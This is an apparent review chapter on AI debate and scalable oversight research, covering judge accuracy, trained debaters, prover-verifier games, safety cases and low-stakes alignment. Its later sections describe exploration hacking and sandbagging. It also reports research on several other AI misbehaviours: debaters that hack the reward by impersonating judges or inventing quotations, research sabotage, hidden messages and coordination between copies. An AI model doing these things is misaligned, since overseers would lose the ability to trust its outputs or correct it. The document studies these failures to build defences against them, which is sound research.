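Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used language models as debaters and weaker ones as judges. They extended the tests from reading comprehension to mathematics, coding, logic and questions that involve images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's answer was assigned at random, but a consultant is easy to beat when it has to defend a false answer half the time. According to a later summary by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

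Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about a little-known technology, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges were not experts, but the researchers hid nothing from them. Accuracy in the debate group rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while accuracy in the consultancy group went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started well below chance, which left it more room to improve, and the two groups ended about nine points apart. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight given to confident judges, raised accuracy after a debate to 65.3%.

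*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern when people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell by 1.3 points with consultancy.

Language models benefited less consistently in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. Without any instructions about what to believe, six of their judges scored as follows:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
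|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. The researchers also gave some judges a general belief about the topic that was either true or false. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false belief and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true one, so the debates mostly strengthened what it already believed. Some other models corrected a few of their false beliefs. These results matter for training because it needs so many verdicts that a model will usually have to supply them.

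Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, may have found part of the explanation. In their debates, a proposer solves a problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. The judge can see the whole problem. The comparison is a fairer form of consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. Gains are in points of macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions:

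| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two differences could easily be chance. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling whether a solution was correct. The judge also checked solutions much less often after a critique, and summarized the critic's opinion instead. In the other three pairs, the critic was better at this than the judge, and the judge treated its objections as claims to verify. Elasky and colleagues present this pattern as a hypothesis, since five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent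 critique accounted for most of the gain.

Human judges have weaknesses that a debater could learn to exploit. In a test with 369 people, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical tricks such as jargon and extra length moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*).

### Choosing the most persuasive of several arguments

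Best-of-*N* selection is an easy way to make a debater more persuasive. The model writes *N* arguments, and another model picks the one a judge will probably find most convincing. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) applied this method with *N* = 16 to questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the quotes they chose, which a program checked against the text.

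| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed much of the gap. Khan and colleagues then held a tournament with 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection and revision. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall skill, so judges were more accurate when the debaters were better. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because those defending wrong answers improved the most.

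The choice of model affected persuasiveness more than selection did, so the rising curve mostly compares different models and is weaker evidence about what happens when one model gets better at winning. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) add in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the trend was unclear among the strongest debaters and that Kenton and colleagues saw a similar trend only in reading comprehension.

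In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied how selection changes the accuracy of the proposer's answers. That accuracy matters more than the judge's if people will later use the answers without a debate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution. After each critique, a weaker Qwen model, which could see everything, estimated the chance that the proposer was right. The researchers could then calculate how often the proposer would be right if it chose its best-scoring solution and the critic chose its most damaging critique.

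When solutions were chosen by the judge's score alone, more selection made coding solutions more convincing but less accurate, while on visual puzzles it improved accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic prevented the loss of accuracy on coding problems. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of typical ones made no measurable difference, although the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. Rebuttals improved accuracy on coding and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. In these tests, most of the benefit came from having a critic at all, and there was little sign that the critic needed to be a skilled opponent.

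### Debaters trained to win

Anthropic (2023) tried training debaters by self-play, with a judge that learned from questions with known answers. According to Arnesen and colleagues, this did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, but their own experiment the following year did.

Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate questions about short stories. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts, and it saw only the parts of each story that the debaters quoted. At each turn, the debater being trained produced two speeches, and the debate continued from both. Training then made the debater more likely to give the speech that led to higher average confidence from the judge. The judge's confidence was the only reward, so training didn't use the correct answers.

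The model won 31% of its debates against other versions of itself before this training and 67% after. On 433 new questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the untrained ones. Training consultants to persuade the same judge did not improve its accuracy. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while the consultants quoted fewer and repeated themselves. Skill at debating transferred almost perfectly to a different judge, GPT-4o, whereas skill at consultancy transferred much less.

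But letting the debaters reply to each other barely improved accuracy. Averaged over training, the judge was right in 77% of debates, compared with 75% of the time when it read two consultants who defended opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. The judge was also as accurate in one-turn debates, where neither side could reply, as in two-turn debates. It seems to have benefited mainly from seeing the best evidence for both answers, whereas the theory relies on an opponent who finds the flaw in a false argument.

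*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a larger experiment by Google DeepMind, in which the debaters choose their own answers. Alice solves a competition mathematics problem, and Bob criticizes her solution. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles. The judge is a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and stays fixed. It can read the problem and the solution but not either debater's private reasoning. The judge votes eight times, Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, and Bob gets the rest.

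In the comparison runs, Alice trained without the critic, Bob, and learned to add remarks in which she impersonated him or the judge. Nearly all of her solutions contained such remarks by 60% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and Alice's reward kept rising as her accuracy fell. With Bob present, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth stayed near its starting level for much longer. Alice's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without him, and 77.3% when an answer checker replaced the judge.

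Training did not make the judge more accurate here, but debate kept it from getting much worse. The two-point gain in Alice's accuracy is small, and the statistics overstate its certainty because they treat several attempts at one problem as independent. It matters more in practice that Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak, because on tasks without known answers nobody would know when to stop training.

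Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. He conceded often at first but almost never by the end, although his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions. In early runs with no length limit on his critiques, he won nearly every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited him to between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and used capital letters for emphasis, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made this judge more reliable, though she adopted similar tactics.

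They also tested whether Bob could learn to be useful when he was rewarded for honesty, with the reward based on the right answers. He became good at recognizing wrong solutions but learned only slowly to convince the judge of the right verdict, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to sway.

The researchers tested whether training had settled by matching Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. Alice improved for roughly the first 40% of training and Bob for the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear cycling. These results are better evidence that training had settled than a steady win rate would be. But every opponent came from the same run and was at most 5% of the training period away, so the test could miss a slow cycle or a weakness that Bob never learned to attack.

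The same paper reports on a concurrent experiment with easier mathematics problems. The proposer's answers again became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse. DeepMind's researchers suspect that the problems were too easy, since the model could solve most of them before training. Both experiments show that a proposer can improve while the critic deceives the judge, so accurate answers after training don't imply an honest debate.

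Experiments have given conflicting results on whether training the critic helps. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, fixed critics did no better than no critic, which suggested that Bob had to learn alongside Alice. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, fixed critics did nearly as well as selected ones. Picking the best of ten solutions may be too little optimization to exploit a fixed critic's weaknesses, whereas training on thousands of rewarded debates might exploit them.

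### Provers trained against verifiers

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced a related family of games for neural networks, in which the judge learns too. A prover gives an answer and argues for it, and a verifier learns to decide whether to accept it. Training the verifier normally requires problems with known answers, whereas debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. These experiments can still show whether a judge becomes harder to fool as it learns.

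*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trained a verifier over several rounds on solutions from a helpful prover, which tries to write correct and convincing solutions, and a sneaky prover, which tries to write convincing but subtly wrong ones. In a test much like one for exploitability, the researchers then kept the verifier fixed and trained a prover only to get high scores from it. They counted the attack as successful once fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct.

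Provers needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that convinced the later verifiers. This is direct evidence that the verifiers became more robust, which a rising win rate can't provide. But the researchers describe their attacks as far from complete and say there is no simple way to check a verifier against every possible sneaky prover. Over the rounds, the flaws in the sneaky solutions also became smaller and more local, and people working under time pressure found them harder to spot. A model could therefore become a better judge while the arguments it faced became more likely to mislead people.

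Solutions that are easy to check may also be less accurate, a drawback known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) aims to avoid this by having a fixed model solve the problem and training a second model to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. In the equilibria of this game, the rewritten solution is checkable and faithful to the original. Training was stable, but that alone doesn't show that the game had reached an equilibrium. The solutions seemed easier to follow without becoming less accurate, though the researchers had not yet measured this with human readers.

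In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) place such games in a common framework and compare several protocols in theory and in experiments. They test the protocols on a toy problem, deciding whether two networks have the same structure, and on a more realistic one in which language models check code. The framework lets researchers change who speaks, how often and to whom while keeping the task the same, which most comparisons between debate experiments don't do.

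### A wider gap between judge and debater

Each experiment so far used one judge or a handful, so it says little about what happens as debaters pull further ahead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this by pairing many overseers with many stronger and weaker opponents. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If an overseer has rating *G* in some game and its opponent has rating *H*, the overseer wins with probability

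1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*H* − *G*)/400</sup>)

An overseer wins 50% of games against an opponent with the same rating, and one game in eleven if it is rated 400 points lower. Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, then compared both with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers.

In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, judges performed better as their general ability increased, but debaters did not, so a judge was about as accurate with strong debaters as with weak ones. The researchers expected this, because the debaters argue against each other. They found similar patterns on two other sets of questions, while on a fourth, general ability made little difference for judges or debaters. These results are more favourable than those for hiding faults in computer code,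 where greater ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. But they don't reproduce the rise in judge accuracy that Khan and colleagues found.

Engels and colleagues also modelled a chain of oversight. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which becomes the next supervisor, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. For a total gap of 400 points in general rating, they estimated these chances of success with the best number of steps:

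| Game | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden faults in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing a simulated AI escape | 9.4% |

They report that these rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger. Debate did best, but it still fails nearly half the time. The estimate assumes that the fitted trends continue and that the debaters oppose each other instead of cooperating to mislead the judge.

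### What a rising curve supports

When two copies of a model debate, the judge's accuracy depends on how much better the model is at defending right answers than wrong ones. Khan and colleagues express this with Elo ratings. If the model's rating is *C* when it defends the right answer and *I* when it defends the wrong one, then

accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(*C* − *I*)/400</sup>)

An accuracy of 76% corresponds to a 200-point difference between the honest and dishonest sides' ratings. If better training adds 300 points to both ratings, accuracy stays at 76%. A rising accuracy curve therefore means that skill has helped the honest side more than the dishonest side, at least for the debaters and questions in the test. This is evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and the contrast with consultancy suggests that having an opponent is part of the reason.

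The same numbers give a rough value for *m*, the amount a debater loses on average by lying in the earlier bound on dishonesty. Suppose the judge is right 77% of the time, as with the debaters of Arnesen and colleagues, and Bob always defends the right answer. Alice wins 23% of the time if she lies and can expect to win half the time if she gives the same answer as Bob, so *m* is about 0.27.

But the bound requires that every lie leave the debater worse off, and an average can't show that. The judge chose the wrong answer in 23% of these debates. If the judge would do so again on the same questions, a debater free to choose its answer would gain by lying on those questions. These debaters couldn't choose, because the researchers told them which answer to defend.

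The curve also doesn't show that play is near equilibrium. If a model keeps learning to beat its earlier versions, those versions were not at equilibrium. The trained debater of Arnesen and colleagues won 82.5% of its debates against the version it started from. Each pair argued both sides of every question, so an optimal player would win at least half of its debates. The starting version was therefore exploitable by at least 32.5 percentage points, yet the judge was only four points less accurate with it than with the final version. Evidently, a judge's accuracy can change little while exploitability changes a lot.

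Nobody trained a new opponent against the final version, so its exploitability is unknown. Such an opponent might find something like the ring attack in Go, or an obfuscated argument, which Arnesen and colleagues say their results don't rule out.

Better play can even make judging less accurate. When the judge favoured long critiques, DeepMind's Bob moved closer to optimal play by writing longer ones. The word limit prevented this by changing the rules of the game.

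## Can a safety argument rest on training that only comes close?

Nobody can yet show that trained debaters are close to equilibrium, so a developer who wants to rely on them needs a safety argument that still works if they fall short of it. Buhl and colleagues wrote the first detailed sketch of such an argument, for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The main danger there is sabotage, such as faking the results of a safety experiment.

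In their plan, the system works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question that would take a person one or two weeks, let it work for about 12 hours, and get back something like a research paper. They then reset the datacentre so that nothing carries over to the next question. The argument that this is safe makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium.
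2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes on at most a small share ε′ of questions.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Buhl and her co-authors conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". They wrote it mainly to find out what is missing.

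### The evidence each claim needs

To show that the debaters play well, a developer would have to prove that good strategies exist within realistic computing limits, and then show that training has levelled off near them. Buhl and colleagues think the main obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids behaviour that training would reinforce. They call this belief mostly a hunch, and they leave the box for its evidence blank in their diagram of the argument. They set aside gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates the training updates, by assuming that the system is only slightly superhuman.

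Debaters might also reach correct answers that they can't easily explain. A model trained on thousands of experiments may correctly predict that another will fail, but need an enormous tree of arguments to convince a judge.

The sketch argues indirectly that good play implies honest answers, because nobody can check the answers themselves. It compares them with the output of a hypothetical computation, *M*, which works through every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge rule on each line of debate. Like HCH, *M* would take far too much computation to run. The developer has to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as *M*, and then argue that *M* is nearly always right. Prover-estimator debate is the candidate protocol for the proof.

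*M* could be wrong even though it leaves nothing out. Debaters could use a word in one sense in one subclaim and another sense elsewhere, and a judge who sees only the last step wouldn't notice. Judges also have biases, which won't average out over training as random mistakes should. Buhl and her co-authors expect dealing with these biases to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They suggest trial debates on questions with known answers, but concede that good judgment in mathematics may not carry over to questions that nobody can check. If the simulated judge is a capable model, the developer must also show that it doesn't deliberately misrepresent human judgment.

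A second part of the safety argument is still missing because nobody knows how to show that small errors in the inputs leave *M*'s answers unchanged. With prover-estimator debate, this gap would make the system less useful but not less safe.

Buhl and her co-authors would prefer that a real safety case assign a probability to each claim. If a developer were 90% sure of each of the four claims, and the doubts were independent, the whole argument would have only about a 66% chance of holding.

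*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique from safety engineering, objects that alignment safety cases mostly justify a finished system at the point of deployment, whereas established industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This objection applies less to the debate sketch than to most alignment safety cases, because its argument includes the sealed datacentre, the resets and the continued training. But the sketch covers only research sabotage in detail. Escape from the datacentre and malicious code in the system's output would each need a separate argument.

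### Guarantees about the limit

The debate case relies on what UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls an asymptotic guarantee: a proof that a process will meet some specification if it has enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human data. The institute's 2025 research agenda presents such proofs as a middle option between tests on current models, which may be too weak as evidence, and full formal verification, which may be too hard.

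However, "enough" training can be a very large amount. Suppose one training method has an error rate of 1/√*n* after *n* steps and another has an error rate of 1/ln *n*. Both errors shrink to zero in the limit. After a million steps, the first method is wrong 0.1% of the time and the second about 7% of the time. To reach 0.1%, the second method would need a number of steps with 435 digits. A proof that covers only the limit would apply equally to both methods.

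A developer with a finite training run therefore needs a theorem that still holds at some distance from the limit, and evidence that the run got within that distance. The theorem for prover-estimator debate allows only a very small distance. Evidence about the run is harder to find. Learning theory can prove that training gets close to the best solution when the problem is convex, which roughly means that every path downhill leads to the lowest point, but training a neural network is not a convex problem. UK AISI hopes that newer theory will fit neural networks better, and expects developers will also need some understanding of what happens inside the model.

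Even then, a guarantee would usually leave a small share ε of failures. Standard theory treats these failures as random, but the agenda warns that an advanced model might be able to choose where they occur. UK AISI notes elsewhere that most frontier developers don't use asymptotic or formal proofs, and that it is unclear whether such methods can scale to frontier models.

### Many small decisions or one large one

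The usual way to handle a small error rate is to use the system only where individual errors do little harm, and to keep training it. *Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a situation, they care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

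Suppose a city asks a system with a 0.1% error rate 100,000 questions about repairs to ticket machines, and each wrong answer sends a technician to the wrong station at a cost of £100. The city can expect about 100 wrong answers, costing about £10,000 in total. If the mistakes follow a pattern, such as confusing two stations with similar names, the developer can retrain the system on those cases.

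Now the city asks the same system once whether to approve a signal change, and a wrong approval would cause a collision before anyone could reverse it. If the 0.1% average error rate applied to this question, the chance of a collision would be one in a thousand, and retraining afterwards could not undo the harm. The chance could be higher, because errors can cluster on rare questions like this one.

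Christiano makes the low-stakes argument precise with three quantities. Let *T* be the number of decisions, ρ the most harm that any single decision can do, and *k* the delay, in decisions, before the system can learn from a new case. To measure the harm of one decision, he supposes that an aligned system makes all the later ones. The total loss compared with an aligned system is then the sum of these single-decision losses. With a perfect training objective and a convex problem, standard theory limits this sum to the order of

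ρ*k*√*T*

The worst possible loss is ρ*T*, so the bound is *k*/√*T* of the worst case, leaving out constant factors. If the delay *k* is 100 decisions, the bound is uninformative for the first 10,000 decisions. It falls to 10% of the worst case after a million decisions and to 1% after a hundred million. Retraining ten times as often lowers this percentage as much as using the system for a hundred times as many decisions.

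Christiano says he can't prove this for neural networks, but he expects something similar to hold because difficulty in finding the best solution should hurt aligned and unaligned models alike. The fair comparison is then with the best model that training can find, not the best that could exist.

A training objective based on debate isn't perfect either, so Buhl and colleagues add a second term for the errors it leaves:

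ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*

As a fraction of the worst case, this is *k*/√*T* + ε′. Online training shrinks only the first term. It helps the system adapt when the questions change, but it can't remove errors that the debates fail to catch.

In the sketch, debate therefore continues throughout deployment. The debaters argue about every answer and action, and the developer retrains them at regular intervals with the same rewards as before. A separately trained "checker" then debates the finished paper several times, on questions such as whether it contains untrue claims, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. As with votes among copies of one model, repetition can catch chance errors but not errors that every debate would miss.

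The remaining errors could still add up to sabotage. Buhl and her co-authors assume that each error does as much harm as it could, and ask how many bad actions, *Z*, effective sabotage would take. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and *Z* is 10. A run would then contain one bad action on average. If errors were independent, only about one run in nine million would contain ten or more.

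But a system that chose its errors could take no bad actions in nine runs and ten in the tenth, and still average one per run. Buhl and colleagues rely on the resets to stop the system from coordinating across runs, though they acknowledge that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating. For example, every copy might sabotage only its answers to questions about how to monitor AI systems. Online training could also make the system more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to cause serious harm than the developer assumed.

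For uses where a single error would be unacceptable, they suggest running debates on many candidate actions before the system carries one out, though they expect this to solve only part of the problem. Christiano warns that even a low-stakes world could be dangerous, because things could get worse in thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

### Harmful choices among good answers

An AI system may be able to do harm without making any errors that would lose it a debate. Suppose a city asks it a hundred planning questions about a new transit line, each with eight equally good answers. The system could always choose the answer that suits a particular construction company. Every answer would be correct, so an honest opponent would have nothing to refute. The choices could also carry a hidden message. Picking one of eight answers conveys three bits, so a hundred answers could convey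 300 bits, enough for a short sentence.

Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, propose a game that would push a model to choose unpredictably among good answers:

1. Bob secretly picks a rule that labels some possible outputs "evil".
2. Alice chooses an output without seeing the rule.
3. If the rule doesn't label her output evil, she wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins as long as he can produce an output that scores about as well and isn't labelled evil.

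If Alice always picks the third of eight equally good routes, Bob can write a rule against that route and win every time. If she picks at random, he wins with a rule against any one route only once in eight games on average. With unlimited computing power and answers that are either good enough or not, the only equilibrium is for Alice to choose each good-enough answer with equal probability.

Pfau and Irving also assume that near every harmful output there is a harmless one that scores about as well. This would be true, for example, if harmful programs were good programs with one removable hidden flaw. Under this assumption, at least half of Alice's outputs would be harmless. They rightly call this a weak goal, since programs that had a security hole half the time would be useless for anything important. The game is more promising against plans that require many coordinated choices.

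Rewarding randomness directly would be simpler, but a model could earn that reward by varying the variable names in a program while leaving the same flaw in it. Pfau and Irving suggest limiting Bob to rules that fit in a short prompt, since no short description picks out an arbitrary set of variable names. It is an open question whether the game works when players have limited computing power and data. Pfau and Irving also warn that if Alice and Bob share a harmful goal, both could avoid exploring the moves that would expose it.

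One commenter thought the idea was heading in the wrong direction, because Bob could reverse a rule so that it labels the harmless outputs evil, which would give Alice a reason to be harmful about half the time. Someone replied in the game's defence that nearly all high-scoring outputs should already be harmless, so an Alice who chose evenly among them would rarely do harm. In a separate reply, someone conceded that keeping the total chance of harm low would require a very strong assumption, which probably fails for hidden flaws in code.

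The commenter preferred to penalize a model for departing from what a careful person would have written. This would directly discourage strange choices, but it needs a steady supply of human work and may keep the model near human ability. To help settle the matter, a developer could train a model on code with security holes, then have it play the game and see how quickly the holes disappear.

### When training stalls on purpose

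Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model sometimes tries. Suppose Bob knows an objection that would expose one of Alice's lies, but uses it in only one debate in a billion. Over ten million training debates, there is about a 1% chance that he ever uses it. Alice keeps lying and the win rates stay level, so training appears to have converged.

The outcome is similar to that of the shared blind spot about frozen switch motors, except that here Bob knows the objection and withholds it. He might do this if he and Alice are the same model and that model prefers that people keep believing the lie.

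*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) describes three patterns that a developer might see. The reward may stay flat, as if training had failed. It may rise and then level off below what the model could achieve. Or it may rise all the way while the model earns it only in ways that preserve its own preferences, in which case the developer couldn't detect the problem from the reward curve.

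In *Resisting RL Elicitation of Biosecurity Capabilities*, Braun, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can be taught to resist training like this. They trained a small open model to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge, then rewarded it for right answers. A version that varied its wrong answers soon recovered, but one that followed a fixed rule usually stayed at chance level for hundreds of steps. The training method compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones, so the model learns nothing when all the attempts are alike.

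In the later experiments by Jang and colleagues, some models held back only when they saw signs of a safety test. They kept learning in other situations, and in one experiment their accuracy under test conditions fell even though training rewarded accuracy. Models that were only instructed to underperform recovered quickly. Resisting training was also harder on programming tasks that gave partial credit, because different attempts then got different scores. This is mildly encouraging for debates in which the reward is the judge's confidence rather than a simple win or loss.

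It is less clear whether models would do this unprompted. Braun and colleagues put models in a fictional military project that gave them a motive and the means to hold back, and found such reasoning in about 10% of trials. Jang and colleagues found it rare when models knew only that they were in training, and more common when the instructions also gave them a motive and a strategy. When models instead discovered the information in files, they held back in roughly a fifth of trials. In many other trials, they reasoned about the training but didn't act on it. To resist a real training run, a model would have to hold back consistently over thousands of attempts, which these tests didn't measure.

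The trained models were also easy to detect. They usually wrote out their plans, and even a monitor given only their final answers could distinguish them from models that lacked the ability. Adding small random changes to a model's parameters partly restored its performance, and training on correct examples restored it quickly.

Detection was much harder when one team tried to deceive another. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities in certain tests, and a second team tried to identify which ones did. The second team got most of the models wrong, even after it was allowed to train them. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored the hidden ability every time. But it sometimes also improved models that weren't hiding anything, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding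 an ability.

Demonstrations of other tasks did not work. This matters for debate, which is meant for questions where nobody can write a correct demonstration. Jang and colleagues suggest using demonstrations from easier tasks or weaker trusted models, and in their experiments recovery carried over to a second test on a closely related subject. It is unknown how far it would carry over from questions people can answer to questions they can't. Experiments on debate itself are very recent. The earliest post about them on LessWrong's *Exploration Hacking* page dates from September 2026.

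### Measuring the gap

A developer who can't prove that training has converged can try to measure how far it fell short. One way is to freeze Alice and train Bob further, as Buhl and colleagues suggest. The developer also needs to freeze Bob and train Alice further, because the bound on lies depends on how much Alice could gain by changing her strategy. Suppose each debater wins half the time. Training Bob further lowers the frozen Alice's win rate to 46%, and training Alice further raises hers to 57% against the frozen Bob. The shortfall δ is then at least 0.07. If every lie lowers Alice's chance of winning by at least *m* = 0.28, the bound δ/*m* can't rule out lies on a quarter of all questions.

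These figures are only lower bounds on the gap, and the Go experiments showed how much they can depend on the choice of opponent. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) suggests that resistance to attack may continue to lag behind average ability. If so, a debater's general skill is poor evidence that new opponents would find no weaknesses to exploit.

A new opponent could also fail for the same reason as the old one. If the new Bob starts from the same model as Alice, he may have the same motive to avoid certain arguments. Starting him from an older, trusted model removes that motive, but he may then be too weak to find those arguments. His training also rewards his average score, which gives him little incentive to look for a lie that Alice tells once in 100,000 debates. The developer would have to train him separately on the questions where a lie would do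 the most harm.

The test also measures how well Alice persuades the judge, which can differ from how honest she is. A new Bob who learns to win with long, confident critiques will lower Alice's score even if she is always honest. The test will also miss any lie that no argument could get the judge to reject. Both problems are smaller on questions with known answers, where the developer can count lies directly, but a model might behave differently once it recognizes such questions.

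Buhl and her co-authors also suggest using a trusted model to estimate what training should have found. Suppose that choosing the best of 64 arguments by a trusted debater raises its win rate from 50% to 58%. Further training should be able to produce a similar gain, so a more capable debater that never improves would look suspicious. This works only for arguments the trusted model is likely to produce. If it produces the decisive objection once in a million attempts, 64 attempts will almost certainly miss it.

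Developers could check any such test on debaters they have deliberately trained to withhold a winning argument, and reject the test if it fails to detect them. Even a test that passes might miss a debater that learned to withhold arguments without being deliberately trained to. The results of Taylor and colleagues suggest that false alarms would need as much attention as missed cases.

### Ruling out the worst case in amplification

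For amplification, the corresponding measurement compares the model's answers with the amplified human's. If 3,000 randomly chosen answers all match, a developer can be about 95% confident that the two disagree on less than 0.1% of such questions. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million matching comparisons, each requiring human work. Even then, the result would apply only to questions like those in the sample, and later rounds may involve very different ones.

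Christiano considered three ways to get a stronger guarantee, that a model would never competently pursue the wrong goal, whatever the input. He was willing to accept failures in which a confused model performs badly. He argued that amplification should make the guarantee easier to get, because the overseer has many copies of the current model to help and could be considerably smarter than the model being trained. Such an overseer might recognize a disastrous answer, so the problem would be to find a model that never gives one.

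**Adversarial training** uses a second system to search for inputs that make a model fail disastrously, then trains the model not to fail on them. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tried this on a modest problem, filtering out story continuations in which someone gets hurt. The researchers built tools that helped people find continuations the filter had missed.

It is hard to know when to stop searching for failures. Christiano imagined a case where finding the *N*th failure takes 2<sup>*N*</sup> seconds. Searching a thousand times longer would then find only about ten more failures, and the model might still meet many others outside training. He suggested giving the adversary more help, for example by amplifying it too or by letting it alter the model's internal activity as well as its input. Those internal changes would need limits, because an adversary with full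 control over the internal activity could make any model fail.

**Verification** would replace the search with a proof that no input leads to disaster. Proofs about large networks are extremely hard, and nobody can write down exactly what counts as a disaster. To address the second problem, Christiano proposed using a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the standard. If a developer could trust the first round's model, its amplified version would also be trustworthy, and a proof could extend that trust to the next round's faster model. Dangerous errors would then not build up from round to round as ordinary distillation errors can.

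A commenter objected that most verification methods need unlimited access to a standard that takes little computation to consult, while an amplified overseer takes a lot. Christiano replied that the overseer's model would need only somewhat more computation than the model under test, so verification should also need only somewhat more. He also thought verification might be manageable if the safety property were easy to satisfy and most of the model's capacity went into its task. The first round would still need a separate guarantee, perhaps from restricting it to a narrow range of questions.

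**Transparency** means looking inside the model for signs of how it might fail. Christiano was more hopeful about using it to find deliberate failures than accidental ones. A model learns intelligent behaviour only if training exercises it, so any part of the network that could competently pursue the wrong goal must already be active during training. Inspectors could look for that part on ordinary training data, without guessing which input would trigger it.

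Training the model to fix what the inspectors find is riskier, because it may leave only the dangers they can't recognize. Christiano advised developers with any doubt about their methods to treat finding one potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project, instead of correcting the fault and carrying on.
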